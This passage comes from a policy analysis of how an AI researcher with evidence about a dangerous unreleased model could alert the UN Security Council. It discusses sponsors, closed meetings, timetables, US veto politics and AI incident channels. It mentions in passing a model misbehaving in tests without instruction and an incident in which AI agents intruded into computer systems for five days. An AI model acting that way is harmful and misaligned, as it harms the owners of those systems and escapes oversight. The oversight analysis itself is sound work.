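France and Britain are the obvious governments to approach. France convened the September 2026 briefing, Britain convened the first AI session in 2023, and as permanent members both will be on the Council whenever a warning comes. Britain also has a government AI Security Institute that tests advanced models, and its staff could help British diplomats judge the warning. Among the elected members, Latvia called for a group of experts on AI and held a debate on the subject in November 2026. Liberia, which holds the presidency in December 2026,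 has warned that hesitation over AI could be catastrophic. Both stay on the Council until the end of 2027.

Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia finish their elected terms on 31 December 2026. Losing Denmark and Greece matters most to anyone with a warning about AI, because both signed the joint statement of December 2025 and Greece helped convene the Arria-formula meeting on AI in April 2025. From January 2027, France will be the only one of the statement's four signatories still on the Council. Somalia's departure matters less, though Somalia called for regular monitoring of AI threats and investment in early-warning systems during the September 2025 debate.

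A researcher who starts looking in December should therefore not rely on a diplomat whose country is about to leave the Council. Denmark and Greece could still co-host a meeting later, and their diplomats could introduce the researcher to colleagues from the new members. Security Council Report suggests that an existing group of interested states could help departing members pass on their priorities on cyber issues, and states could do the same informally for AI.

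Some willing governments may not have the staff to organise a meeting quickly. Coni-Zimmer and Peez found that Western states organised or co-sponsored about 56 percent of Arria-formula meetings between 2012 and mid-2019, although they held only a third of the Council's seats. They thought larger staffs and budgets might explain this. An expert who approaches a small mission should offer a draft concept note and a list of possible speakers, so the diplomats have less to do.

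### Choosing a format and a realistic request

A closed Arria-formula meeting is the best first choice for a warning about an unreleased model. Security Council Report thinks the closed meeting Kenya held with social media companies in 2021 was probably more candid than a public one would have been. The sponsor should invite the AI company, the researcher (or a substitute), and an independent specialist who can question them both.

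Privacy also improves security, because news of a powerful model with weak safeguards could attract people who want to steal it. Once the model has caused publicly known damage, secrecy matters less and a formal public meeting becomes more attractive. A discussion under "any other business" might be quicker than either, but the researcher could not attend, so it suits a sponsor that already understands the evidence.

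The request should be for something members can do without the agreement of all fifteen. The sponsor could ask the company to let an independent evaluator repeat the tests within a week, and ask the United States whether its own officials have examined the model. It could also announce a second meeting two weeks later, giving the company and the United States a deadline. If no answer came, a few members could tell reporters what they had asked for, as Estonia, Britain and the United States spoke to the press after the discussion on Georgia.

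Asking the Council to order the model's shutdown would almost certainly fail, because the order would require a resolution, which the United States could veto. Even if the resolution passed, American authorities would have to enforce it, since the Council's binding decisions are carried out mainly by governments.

### A fast timetable and a slow one

Both timetables are estimates for the hypothetical case, starting when the researcher first sees the evidence.

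| Stage | Fast estimate | Slow estimate | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the evidence and report it internally | 3–5 days | 3–6 weeks | None in the Council |
| Take legal advice and tell the authorities | 1–2 days | 2–4 weeks | None in the Council |
| Persuade a sponsor | 2–4 days | 4–8 weeks | Algeria took up Lebanon's case within three days of the first explosions; Georgia had to approach members informally |
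| Choose a format and meet | 1–3 days | 2–4 weeks | 1 day after Lebanon's letter, 2 after Poland's and 13 after Georgia's |
| Total | 7–14 days | 11–22 weeks | Georgia's case took more than four months, and the July 2026 incident 54–84 days |

The fast timetable requires a lot of luck. A colleague has to repeat the tests immediately, the lawyer has to find a lawful route quickly, and a diplomat who already knows the researcher has to get permission from their capital. The slow timetable is more likely for someone with no contacts at the UN.

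The last stage is already short, so faster Council procedures would not save much time. AI experts could save more by getting to know a few missions' technology specialists before having anything to report. Companies and governments could also save time by agreeing in advance which outside evaluator should check an employee's warning.

Two weeks might be soon enough to delay a planned release or persuade a company to stop using a model internally, but it would be too late for an intrusion like the one in July, which lasted five days. On the slow timetable, the company might have replaced the model with a more capable one before members met, and its representatives could then say the warning was out of date.

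### When the company's home government has a veto

The United States could not veto an Arria-formula meeting about an American company, but it could make one harder to arrange. It could press other members not to sponsor it, question the researcher's competence or motives, and argue that a fault inside a private laboratory is a domestic matter. At a formal meeting, it could keep the researcher from speaking if six other members also declined to vote in favor.

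The Council's habits would help the United States make its case. The NYU Center on International Cooperation points out that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that members can attribute to someone. A private company's model that misbehaves in a test without being ordered to fits neither description well. There may be no foreign victim or accused state, only a risk of later harm.

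America's rivals would not necessarily help either. China might welcome seeing an American company embarrassed, but it has AI companies of its own and might not want to set a precedent. When the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024, China called the subject "highly specialized and technical" and suggested that other forums were more suitable.

The researcher also cannot warn the Council without the American government finding out. A closed meeting for Council members would normally include American diplomats, who would learn about the warning when the invitations went out, if not before. That is another reason to inform the American authorities first. They are also best placed to inspect the laboratory and make the company act.

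Telling the authorities first does give them time to discourage a sponsor. That risk seems worth taking in most cases, because a Council meeting without American cooperation could produce publicity and questions but no inspection. The researcher can limit the delay by setting a deadline, perhaps five days, and approaching a sponsor if the authorities have not responded by then. If the lawyer thinks contacting a foreign government would be illegal, someone else may have to deliver the warning, using only information that is already lawful to share.

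### What one willing member can do

One willing Council member is enough to hold an Arria-formula meeting, so objections from the government concerned do not have to stop it. In May 2019 members held one on the humanitarian situation in Cameroon, although Cameroon and the Council's African members criticized the idea. Coni-Zimmer and Peez write that the disagreement had ruled out a formal meeting. They recommend the format for crises that are still developing, partly because a meeting does not mean that the country will end up on the Council's formal agenda. This could reassure a government worried about one of its companies.

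A meeting would also inform governments that have few other ways of finding out. Only a handful of countries have companies that build the most capable models, and many others have no agency that can test those models. Diplomats from Liberia or Panama would hear the same evidence as their American and Chinese colleagues, and could ask the company about it directly.

Publicity can also move governments, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures. Two days after the September 2026 briefing, the United States announced that it had agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. The briefing was probably not the main reason. Economic officials from the two countries had discussed early warnings of AI threats in New York before their leaders met, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater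 Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the agreement also followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. The briefing added to that pressure, and a warning about a specific model might do the same.

The prospect of a meeting may sometimes be enough, because a company that knows fifteen governments will question it has a good reason to fix the fault, or at least disclose it, beforehand.

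### Other ways to raise the alarm

The UN's scientific panel on AI can give a warning credibility. Its account of the July incident gave governments a version that came from neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. But it appeared roughly two months later, so the panel is better suited to confirming a warning than to raising one. The Council also has no regular way of drawing on such work, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. A sponsor could make up for this by inviting a panel member to question the researcher and the company at a closed meeting.

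The arrangement between the United States and China could be much faster, if it works. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, that the two governments would create a way to communicate about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese statement refers to AI incidents, while the American one refers to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term.

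On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned US-China channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

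The channel would be most valuable if an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese systems, or the reverse. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for incidents, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A message within hours could prevent this, but even the Council's quickest meetings took days to convene. As Bessent described the channel, each government would warn the other about its own country's models, so the researcher could use it only by persuading American officials to send the message. Other countries would not necessarily hear about the danger.

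More countries take part in the UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents, which states agreed to create through a General Assembly working group. By January 2026, 121 states had named contacts. At the Council's meeting on the explosions in Lebanon, Russia urged Lebanon to use the directory and asked other states to answer its requests promptly. Russia generally wants to keep cyber issues out of the Council, so its support suggests the directory is less controversial than a Council meeting.

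The directory would be useful if an AI agent entered another country's computers, because the victim's government could ask its counterpart for help. It would be less useful in the researcher's case, because the dangerous model is still inside the company and private individuals cannot send an alert themselves. States could agree that their contacts will also accept warnings about AI systems that have not yet caused an incident abroad.

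The UN's own staff could also raise a warning if no government will act. In October 2023, two senior officials, Jean-Pierre Lacroix and Atul Khare, asked to tell Council members about difficulties in withdrawing peacekeepers from Mali. Brazil, which held the presidency, arranged a closed discussion under "any other business". Security Council Report recommends doing the same for technological threats to UN operations.

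The Secretary-General can go further under Article 99 and raise any matter that may threaten international peace. António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But his term ends on 31 December, and his successor might be reluctant to begin by confronting the United States over one company's test results.

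The American authorities remain the researcher's best first contact because they can inspect the company. A Council meeting becomes more useful if those authorities have had the evidence for several days and done nothing. If the model has already got into another country's systems, that country's government should hear first, through the cyber directory or directly, because it needs to protect its computers before discussing the intrusion at the Council.

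### Proposals for regular technical access

The "experts" in the informal technology group that first met in November 2026 are mainly Council members' own diplomats who specialise in the subject, so scientists and engineers would attend as guests. When Security Council Report proposed such a group in March, it suggested that the UN's disarmament office coordinate the meetings, which would give outside experts a specific office to contact.

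The group could be too slow for urgent warnings if it too closely follows its model, the older group on the protection of civilians, which meets mainly before the Council renews a peacekeeping mission's mandate. Extra meetings after serious incidents would not help the researcher, who wants members to meet before one happens. For that, the chairs would have to be willing to call a meeting based on test results alone.

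Council members used to hold "horizon scanning" sessions to discuss emerging crises, but this attempt at early warning failed. Coni-Zimmer and Peez attribute the failure to the short time between choosing the subjects and holding the meetings, and to the stigma that governments attached to being discussed. AI companies and their home governments would probably worry about the stigma too. The new group could reduce it by hearing from several companies on a regular schedule, so that an invitation did not imply an accusation. It would still need a separate procedure for emergencies.

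The NYU Center on International Cooperation recommended recurring briefings on AI in September 2026. It considers the lack of structured access to technical expertise one of the Council's main weaknesses, but thinks the permanent members are too divided to create a new formal body or agenda item. Successive presidencies could instead schedule the briefings under the existing item. Members who wanted to continue the practice could commit to it together, as Ireland, Kenya and Mexico did in 2021 when they made women's role in peace and security a priority of their consecutive presidencies. More than 20 current and former Council members have since endorsed those commitments.

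Regular briefings would teach diplomats the basics, so a researcher with ten minutes to speak would not have to spend five explaining what a safety test is. They would be less useful for delivering the warning itself, because if members held one every three months, someone whose evidence emerged at a random time would wait about six weeks on average for the next.

The informal group is therefore the better place for an urgent warning, provided insiders can reach it. At present, an AI researcher with urgent evidence would have to know the right diplomat. The group should publish a contact address, promise a reply within a day and name a specialist who can lawfully receive confidential evidence. It should also tell potential whistleblowers what protection it cannot offer, since an employee might otherwise assume that a UN address is as safe as a regulator's. These steps would cost little and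 not need a Council decision.
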